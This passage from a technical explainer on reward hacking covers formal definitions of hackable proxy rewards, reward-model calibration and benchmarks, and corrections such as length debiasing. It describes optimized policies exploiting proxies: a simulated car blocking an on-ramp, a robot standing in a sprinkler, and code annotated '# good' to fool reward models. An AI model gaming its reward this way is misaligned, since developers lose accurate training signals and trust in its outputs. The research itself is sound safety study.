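with the same positive number k for all prompts. The constants C(x) may vary, as they do in any model trained on comparisons, but k may not. Suppose two equally common prompts each have a good and a bad response, one point apart in true reward, and the score gap is one point for the first prompt and three for the second. A policy that becomes 20 percentage points more likely to answer the second prompt well, and 40 points less likely to answer the first one well, gains 0.1 in average score and loses 0.1 in average true reward. The scores for each prompt alone are a perfect copy of the true reward up to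 scale.

Coarser grading does not avoid the problem, because a simplification is a special kind of unhackable proxy, which the theorem rules out. Suppose the three scores in the earlier example become pass/fail grades of 0, 1 and 1. A policy that gives the third response 60% of the time and the first 40% has an average grade of 0.6 and an average true reward of 1.2. Switching to a policy that always gives the second response raises the grade to 1 but lowers the true reward to 1.

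Skalse and colleagues show that the problem remains even if a competent optimizer considers only near-optimal policies, however narrow the margin. A near-optimal policy can change slightly in any direction and stay near-optimal, so the set of such policies still contains an open set. With the original scores of 0, 1.8 and 2, a policy that gives the third response 97% of the time and the first 3% has a score of 1.94 and the same true reward. Switching to the third response 90% of the time and the second 10% raises the score to 1.98 but lowers the true reward to 1.90. The same argument applies to nearly deterministic policies. The possible loss does shrink as the margin narrows, at least when the same response has both the highest score and the highest true reward, as it does here.

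The theorem also implies that a limit on KL divergence does not remove hackability. Suppose the base policy gives every action a positive probability, as language models do unless developers cut off unlikely words. If the number of actions is finite, any small enough change in the probabilities keeps the KL divergence below the limit, whatever the limit is. The permitted policies therefore include an open set around the base policy. For example, suppose the base policy chooses equally among the three responses, and a new policy moves 3 percentage points from the first response and 7 from the third to the second. The KL divergence is only 0.023 nats, but the average score rises from 1.27 to 1.31 while the true reward falls from 1.00 to 0.96. A tight limit does keep the loss of true reward small.

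### Finite sets of policies

If the set of policies is finite, however, as with the deterministic cleaning robot, Skalse and colleagues prove that every true reward has a non-trivial proxy that is unhackable but not equivalent to it. They gradually change the true reward function into its own negative, without ever making all the policies equal. By the end, every preference has reversed. A preference can reverse only by passing through a tie, so they stop at the first new tie, before any preference has reversed.

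They stated this result for any finite set containing two policies with different visit counts, which is slightly too broad. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects this. With only two policies, a non-trivial proxy either ranks them in the same order as the true reward, which makes it equivalent, or in the opposite order, which makes it hackable. The theorem requires at least three policies whose visit counts do not all lie on one line.

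Even on a finite set of policies, designers cannot always make a proxy rank two chosen policies equally while keeping the rest of the order. Skalse and colleagues studied an environment with two states and two actions, which has four deterministic policies. For one ordering of these policies, some reward function ranks the two worst equally and keeps the rest of the order, but no reward function does this for the middle two.

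The finite-set theorem is little help in checking a particular reward model. It shows that an unhackable proxy exists, but the proof constructs that proxy from the true reward, which the designers don't have. Training on comparisons has no particular tendency to produce such a proxy.

### How large the loss can be

The definition of hackability treats a loss of a thousandth of a point like a loss of a thousand points. For a reward model, a short calculation puts a limit on the damage. Let the error of a response be its score minus its true reward. When the policy changes from π to π′,

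gain in score + loss of true reward = average error under π′ − average error under π.

The right-hand side cannot exceed the difference between the largest and smallest error. With several prompts, the bound is the average of this range over prompts, and the constants C(x) cancel because each range is computed within a single prompt. In the three-response example, the errors are 0, 0.8 and 0, so the range is 0.8. The change of policy reached this bound, since the score rose by 0.4 and the reward fell by 0.4.

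Distribution shift can greatly increase the harm from optimizing a hackable proxy. The straight-line reward model from the length example ranked its training answers of 100, 200 and 300 words correctly, but it is hackable even on those lengths. Writing 300 words 55% of the time and 100 words 45% of the time scores 0.2 points higher than always writing 200 words, but the true reward is 0.3 points lower. The model's errors on the three lengths span only half a point, so a policy change among them that raises the score must lower the true reward by less than that. At 700 words, though, the model overrates the answer by about 12 points. Moving from 300 words to 700 raises the score by eight points and lowers the true reward by four.

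Distribution shift also makes it easier for an optimizer to lower the true reward. On the three training lengths, the ranking is correct, and neither best-of-n nor an exact KL-penalized optimum would lower the true reward. Beyond 400 words, the true reward falls while the score keeps rising, so an optimizer that follows the score will lower the true reward.

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* proposes a graded definition for a related problem, in which an agent plans with an inaccurate model of its environment. Two models count as ε-exploitable only if one policy is better than another by more than ε under the first model and worse by more than ε under the second. The same definition would work for reward functions. If the score's errors span a range of 2ε or less, the score and the true reward can't rank two policies in opposite orders with both gaps larger than ε. Using the definition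 requires a bound on the errors for every response the policy might produce, and nobody has such a bound for unfamiliar responses.

### What the result leaves open

Skalse and colleagues conclude that learned rewards are almost certainly hackable "and so cannot be safely optimized." Their theorem implies that these rewards are almost certainly hackable, but not that optimizing them is unsafe. They say that hackability is far from a guarantee of hacking, and that people had usually been able to avoid reward hacking in practice. They also report earlier experiments in which Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt hand-wrote flawed proxy rewards for several environments. Optimizing the proxy led to reward hacking in five of nine settings.

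One reason for the gap is that the definition is symmetric between the proxy and the true reward. In every hackable pair of policies, moving from the one with lower proxy reward to the one with higher proxy reward reduces the true reward, but training may never make that move. A dishwashing robot that abandoned the dishes and solved climate change would have a very low proxy reward and a very high true one. The definition counts switching from that policy to washing dishes as a hack, but no training run will start from there, so the case isn't worth worrying about. Skalse and colleagues are more concerned about simple behaviors with low proxy reward and high true reward. A policy may learn these early in training, which leads its developers to trust the proxy, and then lose them as optimization continues. They suggest that later work weight each misranked pair by how likely optimization is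 to encounter it, which would require assumptions about how training moves through the space of policies.

The theorem also assumes finitely many states and actions. This is a mild assumption for chatbots, because there are only finitely many responses up to a given length. It is less suitable for a robot with continuous movements.

A more serious problem is that the theorem may not apply to neural networks at all. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens there are about 10⁴⁷⁰ possible responses of 100 tokens, and any network has far too few weights to set all their probabilities independently. The policies that a network can represent are therefore a small subset of all policies and contain no open set. Skalse and colleagues have no general answer for infinite sets of this kind. They give one example that permits an unhackable proxy and another, built from nearly the same policies, that does not.

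Still, restricting the set of policies is unlikely to help much. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* re-proves the main theorem using gradients, the directions in which each value rises fastest. If the gradients of the proxy value and the true value are both nonzero at some policy and don't point in exactly the same direction, a small step can raise one value and lower the other. The same argument applies to changes in a network's weights rather than in individual probabilities, provided that both values vary smoothly with the weights. A policy with a single adjustable weight might be safe, because the two values could always rise together. With billions of weights, the two gradients would have to line up exactly at every setting, which is extremely unlikely. Restricting a policy can also cause training to reach a loss in true value that would otherwise have been only possible, as the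 choice between ambitious and cautious answers showed.

### Hacking relative to a base policy

Laidlaw and colleagues object that a definition under which nearly every proxy fails can't separate good proxies from bad ones. They want a definition to specify what makes a proxy reasonable in the first place, since nobody would call it reward hacking if a designer optimized the negative of the true reward and got terrible results. They also want it to set a threshold below which an outcome counts as hacking rather than just mediocre. They use the base policy for both.

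A reward function counts as a proxy if it correlates positively with the true reward on states and actions from the base policy. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimized for such a proxy achieves less true reward than the base policy. The proxy is hackable if this happens to a policy that is optimal for it.

Laidlaw and colleagues use the example of a traffic simulator in which a few automated cars share the road with human drivers. The true goal is short commutes, and the proxy is average speed. In ordinary driving, higher speeds go with shorter commutes. But when they optimized the proxy, an automated car stopped on a highway on-ramp and blocked everyone behind it. Traffic on the highway sped up, while the commutes of the cars stuck on the ramp grew without limit.

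They tested the definition in five environments. In each, the proxy correlated with the true reward under the base policy, but optimizing the proxy without a penalty for moving away from that policy lowered the true reward. The table gives the true reward, with medians over five runs for the optimized policies.

| Environment | Flaw in the proxy | Base policy | Optimized policy |
|---|---|---|---|
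| Traffic (thousands) | Rewards average speed | −2.28 | −57.38 |
| Pandemic policy | Omits political costs | −12.26 | −29.57 |
| Insulin dosing (thousands) | Puts the cost of insulin first | −72.6 | −599.0 |
| Chatbot | Small reward model stands in for a large one | 16.37 | 9.16 |
| Watering tomatoes | Also rewards standing in a sprinkler, where all tomatoes look watered | 5.86 | 2.35 |

These results show that the definition fits cases people already regarded as reward hacking, but not how often a correlated proxy leads to it. Three of the environments came from Pan and colleagues' work on reward hacking, and outside the chatbot experiment, Laidlaw and colleagues tuned the training settings partly to make sure hacking would occur.

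*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) describes Laidlaw's definition as less strict than Skalse's from 2022. To see the difference in the three-response example, suppose the base policy gives the third response 70% of the time and the first 30%. The scores of those two responses equal their true rewards, so the correlation is exactly 1. If the policy can choose any response, the policy that maximizes the proxy always gives the third, and the true reward rises from 1.4 to 2. The proxy is then hackable in Skalse's sense but not in Laidlaw's. If the policy can only choose between ambitious and cautious answers, its true reward ends up at 1.0, and the proxy is hackable in both senses.

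So even a perfect correlation under the base policy does not prevent hacking, because it is measured only on responses that the base policy gives. The straight-line reward model has the same problem under distribution shift. Its correlation with the true reward is 0.99 if the base policy writes 100, 200 and 300 words equally often. But if a policy optimized against this reward model can write up to 800 words, it will write 800, and the true reward will fall from an average of 5.7 to zero.

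Laidlaw and colleagues prove that learned rewards usually qualify as proxies. If the average squared error under the base policy is at most a fraction ε of the variance of the true reward, the correlation is at least 1 − ε. This result doesn't apply directly to reward models trained on comparisons, because they can add an arbitrary constant to all the scores for a prompt. Suppose two equally common prompts each have one response worth 0 and one worth 1, and the base policy gives each response equally often. If the scores are 0 and 1 for the first prompt but 10 and 11 for the second, the correlation is only about 0.1, even though optimizing the scores also optimizes the true reward. Subtracting each prompt's average from both the scores and the true rewards before computing the correlation solves this problem.

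Laidlaw and colleagues also use the correlation to derive a penalty for departing from the base policy, and this penalty guarantees a minimum true reward.

### Worse than what?

The base policy is a convenient standard because developers can show people its responses and the optimized policy's side by side and ask which are better. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues instead call a proxy reward misspecified (not in the statistical sense) if optimizing it gives less true reward than optimizing the true reward would. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, point out that hackability doesn't show whether the resulting policy is beneficial or harmful. They compare that policy with what would happen if nobody deployed the system.

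Suppose a customer-service chatbot has a true reward of 1.4 before optimization and 1.0 after. The true reward would be 2.0 with the best possible chatbot and 0.6 if customers had no chatbot.

| Definition | Standard | Verdict on the optimized chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Skalse and colleagues | Any other policy with a lower score | Proxy is hackable, since the score rose while the true reward fell |
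| Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues | Best possible policy, 2.0 | Proxy is misspecified |
| Laidlaw and colleagues | Base policy, 1.4 | Reward hacking |
| Marklund and colleagues | No chatbot, 0.6 | Still beneficial |

Comparing the two versions with each other is enough to show that a developer choosing between them should keep the old one. Deciding whether to deploy either version requires comparing it with having no chatbot. If the old chatbot had earned a true reward of only 0.3, optimization could have raised that to 0.5 without reward hacking in Laidlaw's sense, and customers would still have been better off with no chatbot.

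## Testing a reward model on the data it will score

Developers can measure a reward model's errors on a sample of the prompts and responses it will score, though nobody can bound its errors on every response a policy might produce. Public benchmarks are only a partial substitute for this test. Their scores predict fairly well which reward models will pick good responses in best-of-n sampling, but they predict much less reliably which ones will train good policies.

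### What people should compare

During reinforcement learning, a reward model scores only the current policy's responses to the training prompts. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) warns that accuracy on a benchmark's prompts, with other systems' responses, may therefore mislead. A developer should instead sample prompts from the intended use, have the policy answer them, and ask people which response in each pair is better. Finding out whether new prompts or new responses cause the errors takes four groups of pairs:

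| Prompts | Responses from the system behind the preference data | Responses from the policy |
|---|---|---|
| Like those in the preference data | Familiar | Response shift |
| From the intended use | Prompt shift | Both |

A new prompt always has new responses, so the old system answers the new prompts in the prompt-shift group. The familiar pairs must be ones the reward model did not train on.

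Having two people label some of the pairs gives a rough estimate of the highest accuracy a reward model can reach against one person's labels. If the two agree on 73% of pairs, as OpenAI's contractors did, that maximum is between 73% and 84%. It is 73% if people are unanimous on some pairs and split evenly on the rest, and 84% if they split 84 to 16 on every pair.

Some reward models are language models that read two responses and pick the better one. They can favor the first or second response because of its position, so *LegalRewardBench* (2026) presents each pair in both orders and averages the results.

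High-scoring responses matter most because optimization favors them, but random pairs contain few of them. The developer can draw 16 responses to each prompt and have people compare the highest-scored one with one of the others. In the earlier example with a noise variance of 2, the winner of 16 led an average response by 3.06 points in score but only 1.02 in true reward. Based on the scores, people would be expected to choose the winner 96% of the time, but they would actually choose it 73% of the time. The developer should report results for these pairs separately, because mixing them with random pairs would distort the overall accuracy.

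Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, give a theoretical reason to concentrate labels on high-scoring responses. In a simplified model of reinforcement learning, they show that wrong scores below the policy's average score usually do no harm, because training does not make those responses more likely. The exception is an excellent response that gets a low score. They also prove that errors on responses below a certain probability barely affect training, but this threshold shrinks exponentially with the length of the run. The proof does not cover best-of-n, which can find rare responses if n is large.

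### Accuracy and calibration

Accuracy is the share of pairs in which the response people chose has the higher score. Calibration also depends on the size of the gap between the scores. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a gap of d points means the higher-scored response should win with probability σ(d), which is the reward model's confidence. A reward model is calibrated if it is right on 80% of the pairs where its confidence is 80%, and likewise at every other level. Checking calibration can therefore reveal the wrongly sized gaps that make a proxy hackable even when its pairwise accuracy is perfect.

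Expected calibration error, or ECE, summarizes the mismatch. The developer sorts the pairs into bins by confidence, usually ten bins of equal width, and computes

ECE = Σ (share of pairs in the bin) × |average confidence in the bin − accuracy in the bin|.

Suppose the model has an average confidence of 60% on half of the pairs and is right on 58% of them. On the other half, its average confidence is 90% and it is right on 74%. The ECE is ½ · 2 + ½ · 16 = 9 percentage points. Confidence in a choice between two responses is never below 50%, so in practice only the upper five of the ten bins contain pairs.

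A reward model can have a low ECE without being useful. For example, a model that is 50% confident about every pair and right half the time has an ECE of zero. *InfAlign* (Balashankar, Sun and colleagues, 2025) uses "calibrated" in a different sense, to describe a reward after each response's score has been replaced with the share of the base policy's responses that score lower. This conversion uses no human labels, so it does not show whether the model's confidence matches its accuracy.

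### How many comparisons to collect

For an accuracy p measured on n independent pairs, the 95% margin of error is about

1.96 · √(p(1 − p)/n).

At 70% accuracy, 400 pairs give a margin of error of 4.5 points, and halving it takes 1,600 pairs. For the difference in accuracy between two groups of 400 pairs, the margin is about 6.3 points. Measuring that difference to within two points would take around 4,000 pairs in each group, or 16,000 for all four groups.

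Comparing two reward models takes fewer pairs if both score the same ones, because only the pairs on which they disagree affect the difference in accuracy. If they disagree on 20% of 400 pairs, the margin of error on that difference is about 4.4 percentage points. Pairs that share a prompt are not fully independent, so 400 pairs from 400 prompts are more informative than 400 pairs from a dozen prompts.

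Small samples also inflate the ECE, because chance differences between confidence and accuracy increase it whether confidence is too high or too low. With 400 pairs spread evenly over five bins, a perfectly calibrated model would have an ECE of about 3.5 points.

### Translated and scrambled text

LeVine, Pikus and colleagues made an early measurement of this kind in *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models*. They tested a public OpenAssistant reward model, built on the language model DeBERTa-v3-large, on human comparisons of summaries. To create a shift, they machine-translated the English prompts, the summaries, or both into French, Spanish and German, and averaged the results across languages.

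| Prompts | Responses | Accuracy | ECE (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | English | 72.3% | 14.5 |
| Translated | English | 70.3% | 10.8 |
| English | Translated | 65.7% | 20.0 |
| Translated | Translated | 64.4% | 19.8 |

Translating the responses lowered accuracy over three times as much as translating the prompts did. Some of that drop may come from the translations rather than the reward model, because a clumsy translation can make the better summary worse, and nobody re-judged the translated pairs. The expected calibration error (ECE) was already high on familiar data.

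The team also varied the size of the shift by inserting, deleting or replacing random words. As they scrambled the responses more, accuracy at first fell faster than confidence, so the model was most overconfident on moderately unfamiliar responses. With heavy scrambling, confidence fell too, and calibration became better than on the original text, but mostly because the model had low confidence on nonsense. The overconfidence on moderately unfamiliar responses is still worrying, because a policy early in optimization probably produces responses that are somewhat unfamiliar but fluent. Even completely random prompts reduced accuracy less than the team expected, which suggests that the model scored the summaries largely without using the posts they summarized.

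### Detecting unfamiliar inputs from the scores

If a developer could detect unfamiliar inputs, people could judge those cases instead. LeVine and colleagues adapted a method from image classification, the energy score, which for a prompt x with two responses is

−log(exp r(x, y₁) + exp r(x, y₂)).

The energy is high when both scores are low. The reasoning is that a classifier gives high outputs to inputs resembling its training examples, so low outputs suggest an unfamiliar input. The method requires only the scores, so a developer can use it without access to the training data or the inside of the model.

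It detected the translations poorly. AUROC, a standard measure of detection, is the probability that a random unfamiliar input gets a higher energy than a random familiar one, so chance is 50%. It was 63% for translated prompts, 73% for translated responses and 77% for both. The team also reported false-positive rates at a 95% threshold, which usually means a threshold that lets 95% of familiar pairs pass as familiar. At that threshold, about 71% of pairs with a translated response also passed, as did 60% of pairs with both parts translated.

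The energy score has deeper problems with reward models. It depends on the arbitrary constant C(x) in each prompt's scores. Two bad but familiar answers also have high energy, so they look unfamiliar. Worst of all, a policy that exploits the reward model produces high-scoring responses, which have low energy and so look familiar.

### From one dataset to another

Lin and colleagues studied a more natural mixture of shifts by training reward models on one of three public preference datasets and testing them on five others. They used three base language models with 2 to 7 billion parameters. Ordinary, explicitly trained reward models were 71% to 83% accurate on held-out data from the training source, but averaged 62% to 69% on the other five datasets.

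The implicit reward from direct preference optimization is β · log[π(y | x)/π₀(y | x)], where π is the trained policy. On other datasets, it was about three points less accurate on average than these models. But with Gemma-2B as the base model and training data from Chatbot Arena, it was about a point more accurate on two of the five outside datasets.

The gap also affected training. Over two rounds of labeling and retraining, the policy's length-adjusted win rate against GPT-4 rose from 10.1% to 13.9% with the explicit model's labels, but only to 11.1% with the implicit model's.

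Reward models should be compared on the same pairs, because some datasets are harder than others. The explicit Gemma-2B model trained on Arena fell from 75.3% to an average of 62.2% on new datasets, while the one trained on HH-RLHF, a dataset of conversations with an AI assistant, fell only from 70.8% to 64.1%. But the Arena model's average includes HH-RLHF, on which no Gemma-2B model trained elsewhere exceeded 58%. On the four datasets that were new to both, the Arena model averaged 63.0% and the HH-RLHF model 61.9%.

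### Changing the wording but not the right answer

A developer can also test for errors without collecting new labels by editing existing pairs in ways that should not change which response is better. In *reWordBench*, Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025) applied 28 such edits to items from *RewardBench* (2024), the first widely used benchmark for reward models. Each item has a prompt, a better response and a worse one. *reWordBench* tested ten models that ranked near the top of the *RewardBench* leaderboard.

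Paraphrasing the text lowered the accuracy of one leading model, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, from 91% to 75%. In the mathematics items, correct answers always appeared in a box and incorrect ones under a heading. Swapping the two formats reduced the same model's accuracy from 95% to 73%, so it had partly learned to score the format. Replacing letters with characters that look the same but have different computer codes left most of the models with an accuracy between 51% and 63%.

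Some edits pushed models' accuracy far below chance. When Wu and colleagues added the comment "# bad" to each line of correct code and "# good" to each line of incorrect code, eight of the ten models scored below 50%, and one fell from 96% to 10%. Ordinary users would rarely write such comments, but a policy in training could easily learn to add "# good" to its own code. The edits also changed the models' ranking. Of the seven models that output a numerical score, the one that was most accurate on the original items lost first place under 18 of the 28 edits.

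The team then tried to make a reward model more robust. They trained it on human ratings s, and for each response y they had Llama-3-70B write a paraphrase ỹ. The loss for each example was

(r(x, y) − s)² + α · (r(x, y) − r(x, ỹ))²,

with α = 10, so the model paid a penalty for scoring a response and its paraphrase differently. The table compares it with a model trained without the second term.

| Items | Original text, ordinary → paraphrase training | Edited text, ordinary → paraphrase training |
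|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6% → 90.5% | 78.3% → 82.6% |
| Hard chat | 70.6% → 66.4% | 54.1% → 57.7% |
| Safety | 84.6% → 78.9% | 75.3% → 73.1% |
| Reasoning | 86.6% → 84.9% | 65.9% → 69.1% |

Wu and colleagues emphasize that training on paraphrases roughly halved the accuracy lost when hard chat items were edited, from 16.6 points to 8.7. However, more than half of that improvement came from lower accuracy on the original text. Accuracy on edited text rose by three to four points in most categories and fell in the safety category. The training still helped with edits quite unlike paraphrases, such as typing errors and irrelevant instructions.

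Responses selected by the more robust reward model, or written by a model trained with it, beat those from the ordinary one in up to 59% of comparisons. They still won 52% to 58% of the time when the team compared only responses of nearly equal length. But Llama-3-70B both wrote the paraphrases and judged these comparisons, so its preferences may have influenced both.

### Benchmarks and the policies they are meant to predict

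The best models had reached 95% on RewardBench by the end of 2024. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) built a harder successor, *RewardBench 2*, with 1,865 prompts, about 70% of them unpublished questions from real users. For most prompts the reward model must pick the one correct response out of four, so guessing gives 25% instead of 50%. Leading models scored about 20 points lower than on the original, and the best reached 84.1%. No leading model exceeded 66.3% in the hardest category, which tests whether the reward model can recognize responses that follow precise instructions, such as avoiding a particular letter.

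*Diffusion Reward Models* (September 2026) still used RewardBench 2, along with four other benchmarks. The other four include PPE, which has 16,038 human preference pairs, and JudgeBench, which has 620 pairs written by two language models. Specialist benchmarks now cover fields such as law and counseling.

General benchmarks no longer separate strong models well. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 language models as judges, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. They all scored between 83% and 93% on a version of RewardBench 2 turned into pairs, and between 73% and 80% on HelpSteer3, a dataset of human preferences.

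Benchmarks are most useful for choosing a reward model for best-of-n. Malik and colleagues had 113 reward models each choose among 16 responses to questions in mathematics, coding, general knowledge and other areas. The models' RewardBench 2 scores had a correlation of 0.87 with the quality of the chosen responses. Scores on *PRMB* (2026), a benchmark for counseling dialogues, had a rank correlation of 0.70 with best-of-n results in that field, compared with 0.63 for RewardBench 2 scores. The counseling comparison included so few reward models that this difference could easily be chance.

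Reinforcement learning results are harder to predict from benchmark scores. Malik and colleagues trained policies against 17 reward models, starting from a language model that averaged 54.1 on their tests. Very weak reward models gave poor results, but those scoring from about 50% to 68% on the benchmark produced similarly good policies, averaging around 60. The exceptions were reward models built from a different version of the base language model than the policy, or trained on different prompts from the policy. Some of these had the highest benchmark scores but barely improved the policy. Malik and colleagues therefore advise developers to apply the training recipe of a high-scoring reward model to their own base model, instead of using the published reward model directly.

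In earlier work, *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) reported a slight positive correlation between a reward model's accuracy and the performance of the policy trained with it. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that, among top reward models, RewardBench scores correlated negatively with training results.

In 2026, Shang and colleagues still found a weak link. They trained four small language models against 13 reward models each and used another reward model as the true reward. The correlation between a reward model's accuracy and the improvement in true reward was below 0.4 and sometimes negative. With only 13 reward models, a measured correlation of 0.4 is compatible with a true value from about −0.2 to 0.8, but the measured correlation is too weak to use for choosing a reward model.

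Accuracy predicts training results only weakly, partly because some errors help training. In a simulation by Shang and colleagues, the best response had a true reward of 1, a mediocre one 0.8 and all others −1. If the policy started out much more likely to give the mediocre response, training on the true reward first led it to that response, where it stalled. Training on a proxy reward that wrongly scored the mediocre response at −1 led the policy straight to the best one. Shang and colleagues also tried a modified accuracy that doesn't count a misranking as an error if the wrongly favored response still scores below the policy's average. It usually predicted training results better than ordinary accuracy, but its correlations with those results were also below 0.4.

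Lai and colleagues suggest that reward models may also choose the right response for unsound reasons. They compared two models that write an explanation before choosing, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, whose accuracy differed by less than a point on each of three benchmarks. When they trained the same policy with each model, the reward rose in both runs, but the policy improved with Qwen3-14B and deteriorated sharply with RRM-32B. On HelpSteer3, RRM-32B gave unsound reasons for 59% of its correct choices, compared with 40% for Qwen3-14B.

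Across the reward models used for training, accuracy had a correlation with policy quality of only 0.22 to 0.38. A score that required both the right choice and the right reasons had a correlation above 0.92. That figure probably overstates how well the new score predicts policy quality, because there were only a few reward models and the researchers had trained some of them to give better reasons. Another language model, Gemini 3 Pro, wrote the reference explanations and judged whether the reward models' reasons matched them. The method also can't assess an ordinary reward model, which outputs only a number.

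The most direct test of a reward model is to train a policy with it. *EnGRICH* (2026) describes a controlled version in which the starting policy, prompts and training settings are identical and only the reward model differs between runs. Evaluators independent of all the reward models then assess the resulting policies. This requires a training run for each candidate, so a developer would normally use accuracy and calibration to narrow the candidates first. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) points out that if human approval both trains the reward model and evaluates the policy, the errors in the reward model and the evaluation will be correlated. Tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics or working code, can catch some of the errors that human judges would share with the reward model.

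## Correcting a reward model without new labels

If tests show that a reward model scores a policy's responses incorrectly, developers can have people compare those responses and then retrain the model. But labels cost money, and a policy in training can change faster than people can judge its output. Researchers have therefore looked for corrections that use only the developer's existing data and unlabeled responses, which are cheap to generate. These corrections rely on an assumption instead of new labels, and they can make a reward model worse if the assumption is false.

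### Subtracting a known bias

Many reward models favor long answers. Developers often subtract a fixed penalty for each character, but the right penalty depends on the scale of the model's scores, and the preference for length may be stronger at some lengths than at others. Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*, instead estimate the preference from the scores themselves. They assume that every score is a sum of two parts:

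score(x, y) = quality(x, y) + b(length of y).

They also assume that quality does not depend on length, so any trend in the average score as answers get longer must come from b. The developer scores a large batch of responses, estimates the average score at each length and subtracts it from the scores of responses of that length.

Suppose answers of about 100 words score 1.0 on average and answers of about 600 words score 2.8. A reward model compares one answer of each length:

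| Answer | Length | Score | Average at that length | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 words | 2.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| B | 600 words | 3.0 | 2.8 | 0.2 |

Before the correction, B leads by one point, so the Bradley–Terry model predicts that people would choose it 73% of the time. After the correction, A leads by 0.8 points, and the model predicts that people would choose A 69% of the time. The order changes because B's score was high compared with answers of all lengths but typical for a long answer.

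Few answers in a batch have exactly 600 words, so Huang and colleagues estimate the averages by local regression. For each answer, they take the third of the batch closest to it in length, fit a straight line of score against length, and use the line's value at that answer's length. Closer answers count more in the fit. If an answer differs in length by d, and the largest difference in the group is D, its weight is (1 − (d/D)³)³, so an answer halfway to the edge of the group counts 0.67 times as much as one of exactly the right length. They then refit the lines several times, giving less weight to answers whose scores lie far from the line, so that a few extreme scores don't distort the curve.

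The method also requires enough answers at every length and a bias that changes gradually with length. Correcting 300,000 scores takes 30 seconds on one processor, and a few hundred answers can be enough to estimate the curve.

Huang and colleagues applied the correction to 33 reward models and tested them on RewardBench. Subtracting a fixed penalty and then applying local regression raised the average score by 3.11 points. Local regression alone raised it by about 2.93 points and made five models worse, but by only about a point at most. The average strength of the rank correlation between length and score fell from 0.29 to 0.02. The fixed penalty alone reduced it only to 0.21, because it made some models favor short answers.

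They also used corrected scores to choose the preferred and rejected answers for direct preference optimization, with two language models and two reward models. An automated judge compared the trained policies with a reference system, adjusting for length. Policies trained with corrected scores had win rates about 7 to 10 points higher than those trained with uncorrected scores, and their answers were 15% to 24% shorter. The fixed penalty produced much of this improvement. In one of the four combinations, the win rate was 41.0% with uncorrected scores, 48.4% with the penalty and 50.5% with local regression.

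Local regression had a clearer advantage over the fixed penalty when the reward models ranked many different systems, whose answers varied more in length. The researchers measured how much a system's win rate changed when it was told to write more or less. Across eight reward models, the change was 9% to 12% with local regression and 12% to 38% with the fixed penalty.

### When length and quality are related

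If quality did not depend on length, the shorter answer would be better in about half of all pairs. On RewardBench, it is better in 60% of pairs, and in 90% of pairs on the hard chat questions. Huang and colleagues accordingly got their best average result by subtracting 1.4 times the estimated trend, which leaves a preference for short answers. Some of the gain on RewardBench may therefore be specific to that benchmark, where almost any push toward shorter answers would help a model that favors long ones. On data where the better answers are usually longer, the same correction could reduce accuracy.

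The earlier example of a shortcut gives a sense of the possible loss. There, the reward model's best estimate of quality was (detected quality + length)/3, because informed people tended to write more. The average score at length L is then L/2. Subtracting it leaves (detected quality)/3 − length/6, which penalizes length even though longer answers are better on average. Now suppose that lengths vary just as much but have nothing to do with quality, perhaps because a policy has learned to pad its answers at random. The average score at length L is then L/3, and subtracting it leaves only the detected quality. This is how often each score would rank two random answers correctly:

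| Score | Longer answers tend to be better | Length unrelated to quality |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 80% | 67% |
| Corrected | 63% | 75% |

A developer cannot tell from the scores alone which of these situations applies, because average scores rise with length in both. The developer can find out by checking how often people chose the longer answer in pairs they have already labeled, preferably pairs similar to the new data. Which situation applies may also depend on the prompt. A short answer is better when the user asks for a one-line reply, for example, so it may help to estimate separate curves for different kinds of prompts.

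Pooling scores from different prompts can also distort the curve, because each prompt has its own arbitrary constant C(x). If prompts that need long answers have high constants, the curve will rise with length even if longer answers to the same prompt don't score higher. Subtracting the curve would then create a bias toward short answers. Measuring each score and length relative to the average for its prompt would reduce the problem, but this requires several responses per prompt.

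The method can also correct for other measurable features. Correcting for headers, lists and bold text raised the average RewardBench score by 1.86 points. Correcting for length and formatting together raised it by 2.58 points, less than correcting for length alone, possibly because the two features are correlated. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) proposes a training method for handling several biases, including ones that are not linear correlations.

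### Counting old comparisons differently

Importance weighting doesn't require the developer to name a bias. Ackermann and colleagues use it to correct for response shift, since the reward model that best fits the base policy's responses is generally not the best fit for a later policy's responses. They keep the old comparisons but weight some more heavily, so that the old data approximate data from the later policy.

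Let p₀ be the probability of a particular record (a prompt, a preferred response and a rejected one) when the base policy writes the responses, and let p be its probability when the current policy π does. Then

Σ p · loss = Σ p₀ · (p/p₀) · loss,

where the sums run over all possible records. The average loss on the new policy's responses therefore equals the average loss on the old ones, provided that each old record counts w = p/p₀ times. The mix of prompts and the probability of people's choices appear in both p and p₀, so they cancel:

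w = [π(y⁺ | x) · π(y⁻ | x)] / [π₀(y⁺ | x) · π₀(y⁻ | x)].

If the new policy is three times as likely to write one of the responses and twice as likely to write the other, the comparison counts six times. Language models assign a probability to any text, so the developer can calculate w without generating or labeling anything. But the cancellation assumes that the prompts and people's preferences have stayed the same, so these weights correct only for response shift.

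In principle, the developer should retrain the reward model after every change to the policy. That would be far too slow, so Ackermann and colleagues work in stages:

1. Train the reward model on the comparisons with equal weights, then optimize the policy against it for 100,000 responses.
2. Calculate w for every comparison from the current policy, and retrain the reward model on the same comparisons with these weights.
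3. Optimize the policy for another 100,000 responses against the new reward model. Measure the KL penalty from the policy at the start of this stage instead of from the base policy.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3.

The reference point for the KL penalty is moved because the retrained reward model should be most accurate near the current policy. Each retraining took 52 minutes, compared with about nine hours for an ordinary run.

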